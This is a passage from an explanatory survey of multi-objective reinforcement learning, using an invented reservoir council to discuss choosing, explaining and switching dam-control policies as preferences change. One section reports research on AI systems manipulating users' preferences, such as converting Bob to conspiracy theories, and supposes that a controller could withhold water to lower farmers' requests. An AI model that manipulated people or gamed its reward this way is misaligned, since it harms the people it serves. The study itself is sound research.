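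The choice also affects which policies the council should see. The engineers dropped policy E because C beats it on both averages. Suppose C meets 88% of irrigation demand in half of all ten-year runs and 60% in the other half, depending on the weather, while E meets 70% in every run. C still averages 74%. But if the farms need 65% to survive the decade, they survive half the time under C and every time under E. The claim that nobody has a reason to choose E therefore holds only if people judge the policies by their averages.

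Hayes shows that value vectors are not enough to find the best policies when single outcomes matter, and compares whole distributions of results instead. With one objective, for instance, a policy is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every possible level and more likely to reach some. This comparison rules out fewer policies, because an erratic policy with a higher average may still be less likely to reach a low level, in which case it does not rule out the other policy. The council would get a longer list and would have to read a spread of results for each policy instead of a single number.

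### Harm on several timescales

Sometimes neither calculation is enough. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company with three employees and three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. More skilled employees receive smaller doses. The model's settings imply these daily doses, apart from random variation:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
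|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Harm rises most steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and 400 in a 30-day month. If employee 1 always does task 1, employee 2 task 2 and employee 3 task 3, everyone stays below 25 a day, but employee 1 receives 525 over the month.

Mertens and colleagues trained a scheduling policy for each way of calculating utility. When they applied the utility function to each day separately, the policy mostly kept employees on tasks that matched their skill. With each month's total, the policy rotated the employees and kept everyone near 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily level. With the average over many months, it protected employees 1 and 2 by giving employee 3 more of the dangerous work. A fourth policy, trained on all three timescales together, put employee 3 on the hardest task even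 more often. They conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, which it might not have realised by looking at only one timescale.

The paper presents the experiment as an illustration, and it can't support much more. Each method was run only three times, and each calculation used a different learning algorithm, so the algorithms may account for some of the differences. But the doses in the table do show that a schedule can be safe when judged day by day and still be unsafe over a month. Harms from managing a reservoir also occur over different periods. A house can flood in a day, a crop can fail over a season, and a farm may go bankrupt after several bad years. Long-run percentages do not distinguish between these harms.

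### Errors in the scores

The scores in the invented table are exact because the example fixes them. Real engineers have to estimate them by running each policy in a simulator. If a policy's true share of flood-free years is $p$ and the engineers test it on $n$ independent simulated years, the typical error of their estimate is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For policy B, with $p = 0.8$ and 100 simulated years, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The difference between B and C is also 4 points, so C would look no better than B in about a quarter of such tests. E would look better than C on flooding in about a third, so it might return to the Pareto front by chance. If a council set a minimum of 82%, B would appear to meet it more than a third of the time, and C would appear to miss it about a quarter of the time. To reduce the standard error of the difference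 between B and C to 1 point, the engineers would need about 3,000 simulated years for each policy.

Comparing many policies makes the errors worse. Suppose the engineers test ten policies, all with a true score of 80%, again on 100 years each. The best will typically appear to score about 86%, higher than C, purely by luck. In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) sampled 1,000 weight combinations for each test problem, ran each resulting policy for five episodes, and kept those that no other policy dominated. In a simulated motorway task, 12 policies remained. With so few episodes, a policy that scores well by luck can eliminate a better one. The usual remedy is to test the surviving policies again on fresh runs before anyone chooses between them.

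Rare disasters are especially easy to miss. If a policy causes a catastrophic release of water once in 200 years on average, a 100-year test has a 61% chance of including no such release. The policy's score would then look the same as a safe policy's.

More test runs can't correct an inaccurate simulator. If the engineers built it from rainfall records that cover only wet decades, a longer test will give them a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Results also vary between training runs. Mone and colleagues trained their policies for the more complex tasks only once, and they note that other runs would have found different policies and a different front. A candidate set is therefore one of several that the engineers could have produced with the same method.

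A council can allow for some of this if the engineers give it a range with each score. After 100 simulated years, the range for B might be 72% to 88%. With ranges that wide, the council should not reject a policy over a difference of 2 points.

### Grouping policies by what they do

Even if the scores are accurate and the council has seen the spread of outcomes, it may not know how each policy operates the dam. Osika and colleagues made this point in 2024 when they proposed grouping policies by both scores and behaviour.

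Their method starts with a program called Highlights, which looks for situations where the choice of action matters most. It measures importance by the gap between the best and the worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

As in reward decomposition, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from action $a$ in situation $s$. For a reservoir, the gap between the actions' values would be small on a mild day with the lake half full, and large when the lake is nearly full and a storm is coming. Each policy was run 50 times, and its five most important situations were used to summarise its behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for groups of policies that were similar in both scores and behaviour. It returned several groupings, some of which fit the scores better and others the behaviour.

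In the motorway task, the car had to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. All 12 policies avoided collisions well, so their scores differed only on speed and lane. When the researchers grouped the policies by scores alone and then by behaviour alone, most of the groupings agreed little more than they would by chance. Three of the fastest policies had similar scores, but in the videos two of them overtook freely while the third stayed a long way behind the car in front.

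The summary records the situations in which a choice mattered but not the action the policy took in each. Two policies could therefore have the same five situations in their summaries but respond to them differently.

Osika and colleagues suggest showing non-technical decision makers one representative policy from each group. Like any shortlist, this could leave out the policy the council needs, for example if B and C behaved alike and the engineers showed only B.

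### Measuring the mismatch

In the submarine example from the first section, an extreme case, neighbouring policies have similar scores but head in opposite directions. Mone and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the grouping method, built the example to test a way of finding such pairs. They recorded 50 runs of each policy. A neural network converted each run's situations and actions into a point with three coordinates, placing similar runs close together. The average of a policy's 50 points represented its behaviour. Unlike Highlights, this method does not need the policy's reward estimates.

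Each policy then has neighbours by score and neighbours by behaviour, and two measures compare them. *Continuity* is high when policies with similar scores also behave alike. *Trustworthiness* is high when policies that behave alike also have similar scores. With $N$ policies and $k$ neighbours for each, continuity is

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(r(i,j)-k\right)$$

The inner sum covers each policy $j$ that is among the $k$ nearest to policy $i$ by score but not by behaviour, and $r(i,j)$ is $j$'s rank by behavioural distance from $i$. The formula for trustworthiness is the same, with scores and behaviour swapped.

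Suppose the invented policies differ in how many days a year they open the gates fully, and let this number stand for their behaviour. With one neighbour each:

| Policy (invented) | Days with gates fully open | Nearest by score | Nearest by behaviour | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | B | C | 2 |
| B | 60 | C | D | 1 |
| C | 14 | B | A | 2 |
| D | 52 | C | B | 1 |

B is the nearest policy to A by score but only the third nearest by behaviour, after C and D, so the penalty is 3 − 1 = 2. The penalties add up to 6, so continuity is 1 − (2/16 × 6) = 0.25. Trustworthiness also happens to be 0.25. A council that moved from B to C would see small changes in the scores, but the gates would open fully on 14 days a year instead of 60, which might matter to people downstream.

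Mone and colleagues used two neighbours for each policy and compared the left-right submarine with a smooth version, in which the treasures lie along a single descending curve. They then tried two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper.

| Test problem | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right submarine | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Smooth submarine | 0.99 | 1.00 |
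| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.95 |

To check the neural network, the researchers also described the submarine's behaviour by hand, counting its moves left, right and down. The results were similar, at 0.57 and 0.50 for the left-right version and 1.00 on both measures for the smooth version. The low figures therefore reflect a real mismatch between scores and behaviour.

In Hopper, a policy's scores seem to be a good guide to its behaviour on average, but a few pairs with similar scores and very different behaviour would hardly change an average over 160 policies. The researchers looked for such pairs by plotting each policy against the next one along the front. In the videos of one pair, policy 50 lunges forward with large movements, while policy 51 stays more upright and moves more smoothly. In another pair, policy 83 makes aggressive jumps and often loses its balance,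 while policy 84 takes smaller, more careful steps, a difference that would matter to someone who had to pay for repairs.

People can't always see how a flagged pair of policies differs. The researchers also flagged policies 12 and 13 of HalfCheetah, but the differences were not immediately apparent when they watched the videos. The neural network adds some error too. In the smooth submarine problem, every step along the front should change behaviour by the same amount, but the measured distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. The largest distances in the left-right version were much higher, at about 1.75. Small differences between pairs probably mean little, but large ones justify watching the videos.

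If the council decides a difference matters, it can choose the policy whose behaviour it prefers or ask the engineers to add the missing objective.

### Which behaviour produces the trade-off

A council that has settled on B may want to know what B does to achieve its scores. Reward decomposition can explain one opening of the gates, but not a habit that lasts for weeks. *TREX* looks for such habits by removing them from the training data and measuring what changes. For each setting of the weights, the method has five steps:

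1. Record the trained controller. The researchers recorded 25 runs of up to 500 time steps and made 5% of the actions random for variety.
2. Cut the recordings into short segments, here 20 steps long with a small overlap, and convert each segment into a list of numbers with a neural network.
3. Group similar segments into clusters.
4. Train a stand-in for the controller on all the recordings. Then train one more policy for each cluster, leaving out that cluster's segments.
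5. Compare the scores of each of these policies with those of the stand-in.

If removing a cluster raises one score and lowers another, the behaviour in that cluster helps produce the trade-off. For example, one cluster of policy B's segments might show the gates opening early in spring to make room for meltwater. If a policy trained without those segments provided more irrigation but fewer flood-free years, the council would know that the early release protects the shore but leaves less water for the farmers.

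The researchers tested the method on three simulated robots. HalfCheetah has two objectives, speed and saving energy, and at equal weights its results were:

| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Removing cluster 0 made the robot faster but less energy-efficient, so the behaviour in that cluster must save energy and reduce speed. Consistent with this, the recordings show small, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in the other two. The paper's discussion section states the reverse, that removing cluster 0 saved energy and reduced speed, but this contradicts the paper's table and appears to be a mistake.

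The paper also combines the changes into one attribution score:

$$\left|\,w_1\,\Delta R^1 - w_2\,\Delta R^2\,\right|, \qquad \Delta R^i = \frac{R^i_{\text{all}} - R^i_{\text{without}}}{R^i_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $R^i_{\text{all}}$ is the stand-in's score on objective $i$ and $R^i_{\text{without}}$ is its score without the cluster. (The printed formula has the first objective's change in both places, evidently a misprint.) For cluster 0, the changes are −0.340 and 0.148, so equal weights of 0.5 give 0.244. The paper's HalfCheetah table has 0.488 because it leaves out the weights, although the table for a swimming robot includes them. At equal weights, the omission doubles every score and leaves the order of the clusters unchanged. With a weight of 0.75 on speed, the table gives clusters 3 and 5 scores of 0.052 and 0.028, but both come to about 0.016 when the weights are included. The omission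 therefore makes cluster 3 look much more influential than cluster 5.

The comparison depends on how well the stand-in imitates the controller. At equal weights, the controller scored 1,975 for speed, and the stand-in was about 10% slower. The changes in speed after removing a cluster were larger, at 24% to 34%. When energy saving had a weight of 0.75, the stand-in was 11% slower than the controller, and the largest change in speed after removing a cluster was only 16%. The tables also give one figure for each policy and don't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers trained the same policy again, so some of the smaller effects could be chance.

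The method also helps little with the submarine's problem, because it measures influence only through the objectives. If the engineers removed every segment in which the submarine heads left, the new policy might go right and earn almost the same scores. The attribution score would then be close to zero, even if the direction mattered a lot to the owner. Similarly, in one cluster for a four-legged robot called Ant, the robot did not move at all. Removing that cluster barely changed the scores, so its attribution score was only 0.006, although an owner would still want to know why the robot sometimes stands still.

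### Untested with decision makers

None of these three projects reports a test with decision makers. The researchers watched the videos themselves and judged whether the differences were visible. They knew which policies or clusters their methods had picked out, and they know far more about simulated robots than a council knows about dam controllers. Osika and colleagues call user studies a critical next step. In *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rosero, who also worked on *TREX*, lists how to evaluate such explanations among the field's open questions and notes that existing measures of quality may not apply when there are several objectives.

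Osika and colleagues propose giving people a problem and a set of policies, adding information about groups and behaviour, and seeing which format leads to better decisions. The left-right submarine would suit such a test because it has right and wrong answers. The researchers could tell participants that the waters on the left are off limits and then ask them to choose a policy. Some would see only the scores, while others would also see the flagged pairs and videos. The researchers could then count how many people in each group sent the submarine left.

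## What counts as a change of preference

Suppose the invented council chose policy B two years ago and now asks for D. It may have changed its mind, or it may instead have learned something about the reservoir, answered carelessly, or had members voted out. At least six events can look like a change of preference, and they call for different responses.

| What happened | Invented example | What it calls for |
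|---|---|---|
| The council values things differently | After a flood, its weight on irrigation falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | A switch from B to D, if the change lasts |
| It learns new facts | Engineers find that B keeps 70% of years free of flooding, not 80% | Corrected scores and a new choice with the same weights |
| It discovers a preference | It asked for 82% flood-free years, then sees B and likes it better than C | A revised request, and a switch from C to B |
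| It answers inconsistently | A member prefers B to D on Monday and D to B on Thursday | More questions, and no switch yet |
| Someone else takes over | Voters elect a council that cares more about flooding | A new choice by the new council |
| The system shapes the preference | Farmers stop asking for water that officials told them was impossible to supply | Correct information first, then a new choice |

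New facts can change which policy is best without any change of preference. If B's score for flood-free years is really 70, its overall score with equal weights is 77.5, and C is best with 79. Hayes and colleagues separate preference changes from changes in the decision problem itself. A stored set of policies is meant for preference changes. If the climate has become wetter, every score in the table is out of date, and the engineers may have to train new policies.

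When a council asks for D after a flood, its reason can be hard to classify. Under B, the shore floods in one year out of five on average, so a single flood is no reason to doubt the score. Three floods in three years would be a reason, because the chance of that is under 1% if the years are independent. But a council that has just visited flooded homes may also ask for D because it has learned how much damage a flood does, has come to care more about the families, or is simply upset.

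### Preferences formed while choosing

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet ask more to sell the second bet. The people had not changed their minds between the questions. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often work out a preference in response to a question, so the form of the question affects the answer. A council might favour D when it compares policies side by side, but offer to pay more for A because extra water has an obvious price.

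Kanwal and Tran (2026) review this research in *Constructive Alignment* and conclude that asking people for their preferences can change those preferences. Choosing can also change them, since people tend to rate an option more highly after they have chosen it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. So if the council is happy with B after two years, that is only weak evidence that B was the right choice.

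Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and broad values. After the flood, a council that has always wanted to keep families safe may raise its weight on flooding because it now knows what a flood does to them. In these terms, it has changed a practical goal to serve the same broad value.

### Plans outside the original request

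People also discover preferences when they see what is available. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8, but would gladly accept a lower rating for meals at less than half the price. The traveller can't say in advance how much lower, because that depends on the restaurants.

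To test such trade-offs, they asked 20 students at their own institution to choose between two travel plans for a described traveller. One plan met the traveller's original request and the other didn't. In half of the cases, the plan that didn't meet the request made up for it with something the traveller cared about. In the other half, it offered something the traveller didn't care about.

| What the plan outside the request offered | People who chose it, out of 10, in each of six scenarios | Total |
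|---|---|---|
| Something the traveller valued | 7, 8, 6, 7, 8, 6 | 42 of 60 |
| Something the traveller did not value | 1, 0, 1, 5, 1, 3 | 11 of 60 |

The participants usually kept to the request when the alternative offered nothing useful, so they were not simply attracted to novelty. They hadn't written the requests themselves, though, and they had a description of what the traveller valued. The study shows that people can recognise when a plan outside a request suits someone better, but not how often they would abandon a request of their own.

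The researchers also used a simulated user to compare ways for a language model to revise a request before planning a trip. The model could ask ten questions about preferences or show the user ten plans that the request excluded, one at a time. They measured the share of plans acceptable to the user that the revised request allowed, weighting each plan by how clearly the user liked it. This share was 10% after the model asked questions and 44% after it showed plans. A separate planner then found an acceptable plan in 22% of cases after questions and 35% after plans were shown.

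The simulated user had fixed preferences, so all of this improvement came from discovery. Zhang and colleagues note that real users may instead form or change their preferences as they see options. An observer who saw only the original request and the final choice could not tell which had happened.

The method can also express an exception to a request. The council could ask for at least 82% flood-free years, or at least 80% if irrigation is at least 85%. This would allow B, which the original minimum ruled out. If the council accepts the exception, 82% was never a strict minimum, and the switch from C to B corrects the original request. If 82% is a legal minimum, the council can't make the exception, even if it prefers B.

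### Telling a change from noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's answers vary when the question stays the same. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions. The sessions took place over up to two weeks, and each had 60 comparisons. Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session.

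On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated scenario 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the scenario involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a model of each person's choices in each session. A person's models matched somewhat less closely the further apart the sessions were, so some people may have changed how they made decisions.

In Keswani and colleagues' study, some participants came to rely more on the factor that mattered most to them. They might have been tired, or might have worked out what they cared about. The researchers say that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. The participants were members of the public answering hypothetical questions over a few days, so the study provides little evidence about how a council's priorities change over years.

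The council could use repeated questions to judge whether a change is real. Suppose a member who used to prefer B to D now prefers D. Before this answer, there was a 10% chance that the member's settled view had changed, and people depart from their settled view 10% of the time. If the member chooses D in $n$ separate answers in a row, the chance that the view has changed is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9^n}{0.1 \times 0.9^n + 0.9 \times 0.1^n}$$

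This is 50% after one answer, 90% after two and 99% after three. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they would not be if the member answered all three questions in the week after a flood. Spreading the questions over several months would make the errors more independent.

### Shifting priorities at real reservoirs

Researchers have examined whether dam operators change their priorities after extreme events. *Modelling Tradeoffs Evolution in Multipurpose Water Systems Operation* (Mason, Gazzotti and colleagues, 2015) simulates 50 years of operation at Lake Como in Italy, where the operator has to prevent floods on the shore and supply farms downstream. In the simulation, virtual agents that each represent one objective periodically negotiate a policy, gradually accepting worse compromises until they agree. An agent whose objective has recently done badly concedes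 less, so the policy shifts towards that objective.

The researchers report that the model reproduced the recorded water releases well and captured how the operator's risk aversion changed after very wet and very dry periods. *Identifying and Modeling Dynamic Preference Evolution in Multipurpose Water Resources Systems* (Mason, Giuliani and colleagues, 2018) presents a later version that adds *availability bias*, the tendency to judge events as more likely when they come easily to mind. The researchers tested that version on an artificial lake, so its results do not show how real operators behave.

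Availability bias also makes it less clear that the operator's preference has changed. An operator who expects more floods after seeing one has changed a belief, perhaps wrongly, and may care about floods as much as before. In that case, the operator needs a better estimate of the risk, and a new policy would be based on a mistake.

The same problem affects attempts to detect a change from an operator's behaviour. In *Inferring human preferences in multisector systems via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Giuliani and Castelletti (2024) looked for the preferences that would best explain how Lake Como had been operated, and so worked out the trade-off between flood control and water supply. Repeating the analysis for different periods could reveal a shift, but an operator who starts lowering the lake earlier in the year may either care more about floods or expect more rain, so the council would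 have to ask which it was.

Priorities also shifted at Wivenhoe Dam in Australia, which was built after severe floods in Brisbane in 1974. During a long drought, the emphasis moved from flood control to storing water. The drought was a good reason to value stored water more, but floods were still possible. In January 2011, Brisbane flooded while the reservoir held a lot of water. Ford and Gardner, in *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*, recount that a trial judge held three public bodies liable for about 800 million Australian dollars in damages, and that an appeal court overturned the decision in September 2021.

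### Farmers who stop asking

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which form when people come to want something less because they cannot have it. He distinguished this process from deliberately training oneself to want less, because the fox does not notice what it is doing.

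Suppose the council chose C, which supplies 296 million cubic metres of the 400 million the farms need. Officials tell the farmers that this is the most the reservoir can supply, although A and B supply more. The farmers plant crops that need less water and reduce their requests to 300 million. The council later drops its 82% floor and gives both objectives equal weight, but the engineers now measure irrigation against the reduced requests.

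| Policy (invented) | Water supplied (million m³) | Weighted sum, full demand | Weighted sum, reduced requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | 77.5 | 80 |
| B | 340 | **82.5** | 90 |
| C | 296 | 79 | **91.3** |
| D | 240 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| E | 280 | 76 | 87.7 |

B would win if judged against full demand, but C wins against the reduced requests because it meets almost 99% of them. The farmers lose 44 million cubic metres a year because they stopped asking for that water. The council might even take the lack of complaints as a sign that C was a good choice.

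Elster suggested that reversibility helps separate adaptation from learning. If the farmers tried the new crops and learned that they prefer them, they should still prefer them when more water is available. If they want the old crops back as soon as they hear about A and B, their lower requests reflected what they thought was possible. Even then, they may have wanted the water all along and seen no point in asking, in which case only their requests adapted. The test can also wrongly indicate learning, because a farmer who has paid for new equipment may keep growing the new crops despite preferring the old ones.

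The council should therefore tell the farmers what A and B can supply before it asks what they want. It should also keep the original demand figures, since a score based only on current requests improves whenever people give up and ask for less.

### Influence by the system itself

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. They describe a person's state of mind as $\theta$, which determines the reward $R_\theta$ that the person would give to each action. The system's actions can affect both the world and $\theta$. The designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge the system. Two obvious options are

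$$U_{\text{current}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The first formula uses the preferences the person has at each moment, and the second always uses the original ones.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them, so the first showing counts as −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later showing counts as +100. Under $U_{\text{current}}$, the total is zero after the second step and positive from the third, so the system's best policy is to convert Bob.

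Using the original preferences causes other problems. If Bob starts as a believer, $U_{\text{initial}}$ rewards the system for keeping him one, even if he would later have changed his mind. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. Under $U_{\text{initial}}$, the system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

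Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules, and find a weakness in each:

| Preferences used to judge the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those held at the end | Ignores what people wanted before they were influenced |
| Those held at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Those people would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them |
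| Those held at each moment, with no influence allowed | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Those held now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still permits clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which is correct |
| All the preferences a person could come to have, none of which may fare worse than if the system did nothing | May allow only doing nothing |

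The last rule resembles dominance. If the council applied it to a change of policy, counting keeping the current policy as doing nothing, a switch from E to C would pass because C dominates E. No switch between A, B, C and D would pass if the council could come to care about either objective alone. The rule would protect every possible future council from a bad change, but it would also block all the changes that need a decision, which are those that trade one objective for the other.

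Carroll and colleagues built simple examples to show that each rule can fail, but did not measure how often real systems influence people in these ways. A system has an incentive to influence people when its score depends on what they say or request. A dam controller trained on water levels and releases would have no such incentive. But if it were trained on the percentage of requests met, in a simulator where farmers ask for less after several dry years, it could learn to withhold water early on to reduce later requests. It could not improve its score that way if demand were fixed at 400 million cubic metres.

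In later work, Keswani and colleagues present their kidney study partly as an answer to calls from Carroll's group and others for data on changing preferences. Kanwal and Tran propose a framework in which designers regulate how a system influences people, for example by requiring that people endorse the changes to their preferences on reflection and that the system does not manipulate them. They do not test the framework on a working system.

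In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, the most disliked trait in the survey. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others objected to bias. However, a system that helps a council choose cannot avoid all influence, because it has to show the policies in some order.

### Should the policy follow the preference?

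The argument for following a new preference is that the council chose B because B best suited its preferences. Those preferences have changed, and D now suits them better. Since D is available, the council should switch to it.

Switching after every new answer would be a poor rule, since some answers are noise. But noise doesn't justify favouring the old policy, B, because the answers that led to it may have been just as unreliable. The council can ask again over several months and switch if the new preference persists. It should require less confirmation when a switch is easy to reverse, and more when farmers would have to replace an orchard.

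Deciding what to do is harder when the system caused the change. Rejecting every preference the system influenced would go too far, because people also change their minds for good reasons when a system teaches them something. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's example could equally describe influence that seems desirable. The council could ask whether people still hold the preference once they know how it arose and what else is available. This would work for the farmers, who were misinformed, but Bob might remain a believer even after learning exactly how he became one. In cases like Bob's, the council needs evidence that the influence didn't affect, such as what people wanted beforehand or what similar people who were never exposed to it want.

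Earlier preferences may also keep some authority. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. Her first request has authority because she foresaw the second and tried to guard against it, and it was pointless if the assistant obeys the second. A council could similarly pass a rule requiring 82% flood-free years because it expects to be tempted during a drought. Most old preferences were not meant to guard against later ones. If the council chose C because it liked C at the time, that choice does not bind it now. Even a deliberate rule needs some way to repeal it, perhaps two votes six months apart, or the council could be stuck with a mistake.

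In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that people whose values will change should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose the council now gives irrigation a weight of 0.7, which favours A, but expects to give it 0.3 in ten years, which would favour D. Counting both equally is the same as using a weight of 0.5, so B wins, although the council would not choose it at either time. Someone still has to decide how much each self counts, and the calculation assumes that a point of utility means the same now as in ten years. Also, after an election, the old and new councils are different people, and the new one has the authority to choose.

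Other people may have relied on the old policy. In Brisbane, many residents believed that the dam had made the city safe from floods, which encouraged building on land that could still flood. In military purchasing, the switching costs that Hayes and colleagues warn about include financial penalties, extra training and a period in which the forces are unbalanced. These costs are a reason to switch less often, but they don't rule out switching. If $u$ is the council's new annual utility and $K$ is the cost of the change on the same scale, switching from B to D is worthwhile over $T$ years when

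$$T\left(u(D)-u(B)\right) > K$$

With a weight of 0.3 on irrigation, D is better than B by 3 points a year. If switching causes a one-time loss of 12 points, the council should switch only if it expects to keep its new preference for more than four years. The farmers would bear most of the loss and the households on the shore would get most of the gain, so the council might also give the farmers notice or compensate them.

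## Changing policy without retraining

Once the council has decided to follow a new preference, the engineers need a policy that suits it. They may be able to get one without further training by picking a policy they stored earlier, using a network that takes the preference as an input, or combining existing policies into a new one. Whether this works depends on what has changed.

### The cost of keeping an outdated policy

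If the council keeps its old policy, it loses the difference between the best available score and the old policy's score, both calculated with the new weights:

$$\text{loss}(\pi, \mathbf{w}) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$$

For the invented reservoir, let $w$ be the weight on irrigation, with the rest on flood-free years.

| Change in $w$ (invented) | Old policy | Best policy now | Yearly loss from keeping the old policy | Effect of switching on irrigation and flood-free years |
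|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.5 | A | B | 5 points | −10 and +20 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | B | B | none | none |
| 0.68 to 0.65 | A | B | 0.5 points | −10 and +20 |

A leads B by 84.5 to 83.5 at a weight of 0.7 but trails by 77.5 to 82.5 at 0.5. Moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change the choice, because B is best at both. The move from 0.68 to 0.65 is much smaller, but it changes the choice from A to B because the two tie near 0.667. The council gains only half a point by switching, while the farmers lose as much water as they would if the weight moved from 0.7 to 0.5.

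Losses from switching are a reason to ignore such small gains. Suppose any switch between A and B causes a one-time loss of 12 points and the council expects to keep its new preference for four years. It should switch from A to B only if $4(20-30w) > 12$, which means $w$ is below about 0.57. It should switch back only if $w$ rises above about 0.77. Between these values it should keep whichever policy it already has, so small changes in $w$ around 0.667 would not make the farmers switch back and forth.

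Having a set of policies is worth more when preferences change by larger amounts. If every weight from 0 to 1 were equally likely, a council that always kept B would average 82.5 points. A council that could switch freely between A, B and D would average 87.0, before any switching costs.

### Looking up a stored policy

The simplest method is to store each policy with its value vector and pick the one that scores highest under the new weights:

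$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$$

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes how Natarajan and Tadepalli used this rule in 2005. When the weights changed, their program stored the current policy, picked the best of its past policies for the new weights, and continued training from that policy. This worked much better than training from scratch each time.

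If the stored policies form a coverage set, the engineers can choose among them without further training. There are infinitely many possible utility functions, but Hayes and colleagues point out that a finite number of policies can cover them. The calculation needed to choose one is trivial, even for the 327 policies of the Nile study. This method also works for preferences that are not weighted sums, such as the council's floor of 82% flood-free years, provided the engineers kept C.

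To switch policies without retraining, engineers must first train a set of them. Abels and colleagues object that there is often too little time to learn a whole set in advance, and that much of the training goes into weights nobody is using. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) accepts that a set takes longer to train than one policy but makes switching easy. Zeng's method tries to save time by asking the user to pick a favourite at each stage of training and then searching only for policies that improve on it. With simulated users, it tended to reach a preferred policy faster than a method that didn't ask, especially when the user cared mostly about one objective, but it could also get stuck. If the user later changes their mind, they have fewer policies to choose from outside the region they used to like. They can return to an older policy there, but it may be a poor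 one.

### One network for many preferences

A single preference-conditioned network replaces the stored set. Hayes and colleagues describe an early version from 2012, in which Castelletti and colleagues added the weights to the description of the situation and used one training process to learn a policy for every combination of weights.

Abels and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks. For each action $a$ in situation $s$, their network estimates a list of future rewards $\mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w})$, one for each objective, and the system takes the action with the highest sum under the weights $\mathbf{w}$. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that the user only has to change $\mathbf{w}$ to change the policy.

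A network that keeps learning can also forget. If the council used a weight of 0.7 for years, further training on that weight alone could ruin the network's behaviour at 0.3. Abels and colleagues therefore train on each recorded experience twice, once with the current weights $\mathbf{w}$ and once with weights $\mathbf{w}'$ drawn at random from those used before:

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,\left|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w})\right| + \left|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}'} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w}')\right|\,\right]$$

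The target $\mathbf{y}$ is the reward that followed the action plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. The method also keeps a varied collection of complete past runs, because experience gathered under one policy can be a poor guide to another. In the test problem, Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel while prices change. The preference weights fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. Of the methods compared, only this network both adapted quickly to rare, sudden changes and reached the best policies when the weights changed regularly.

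Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, found a way to learn faster from the same experience. Suppose that, early in training, a network for the reservoir has discovered A and D but matched them to the wrong weights. It follows D at 0.7, where A would score 84.5 and D scores 70.5, and it follows A at 0.3, where the scores are reversed. The older update for 0.7 uses only the estimates made for 0.7, so it makes no use of A. Yang and colleagues search the estimates made for all weights:

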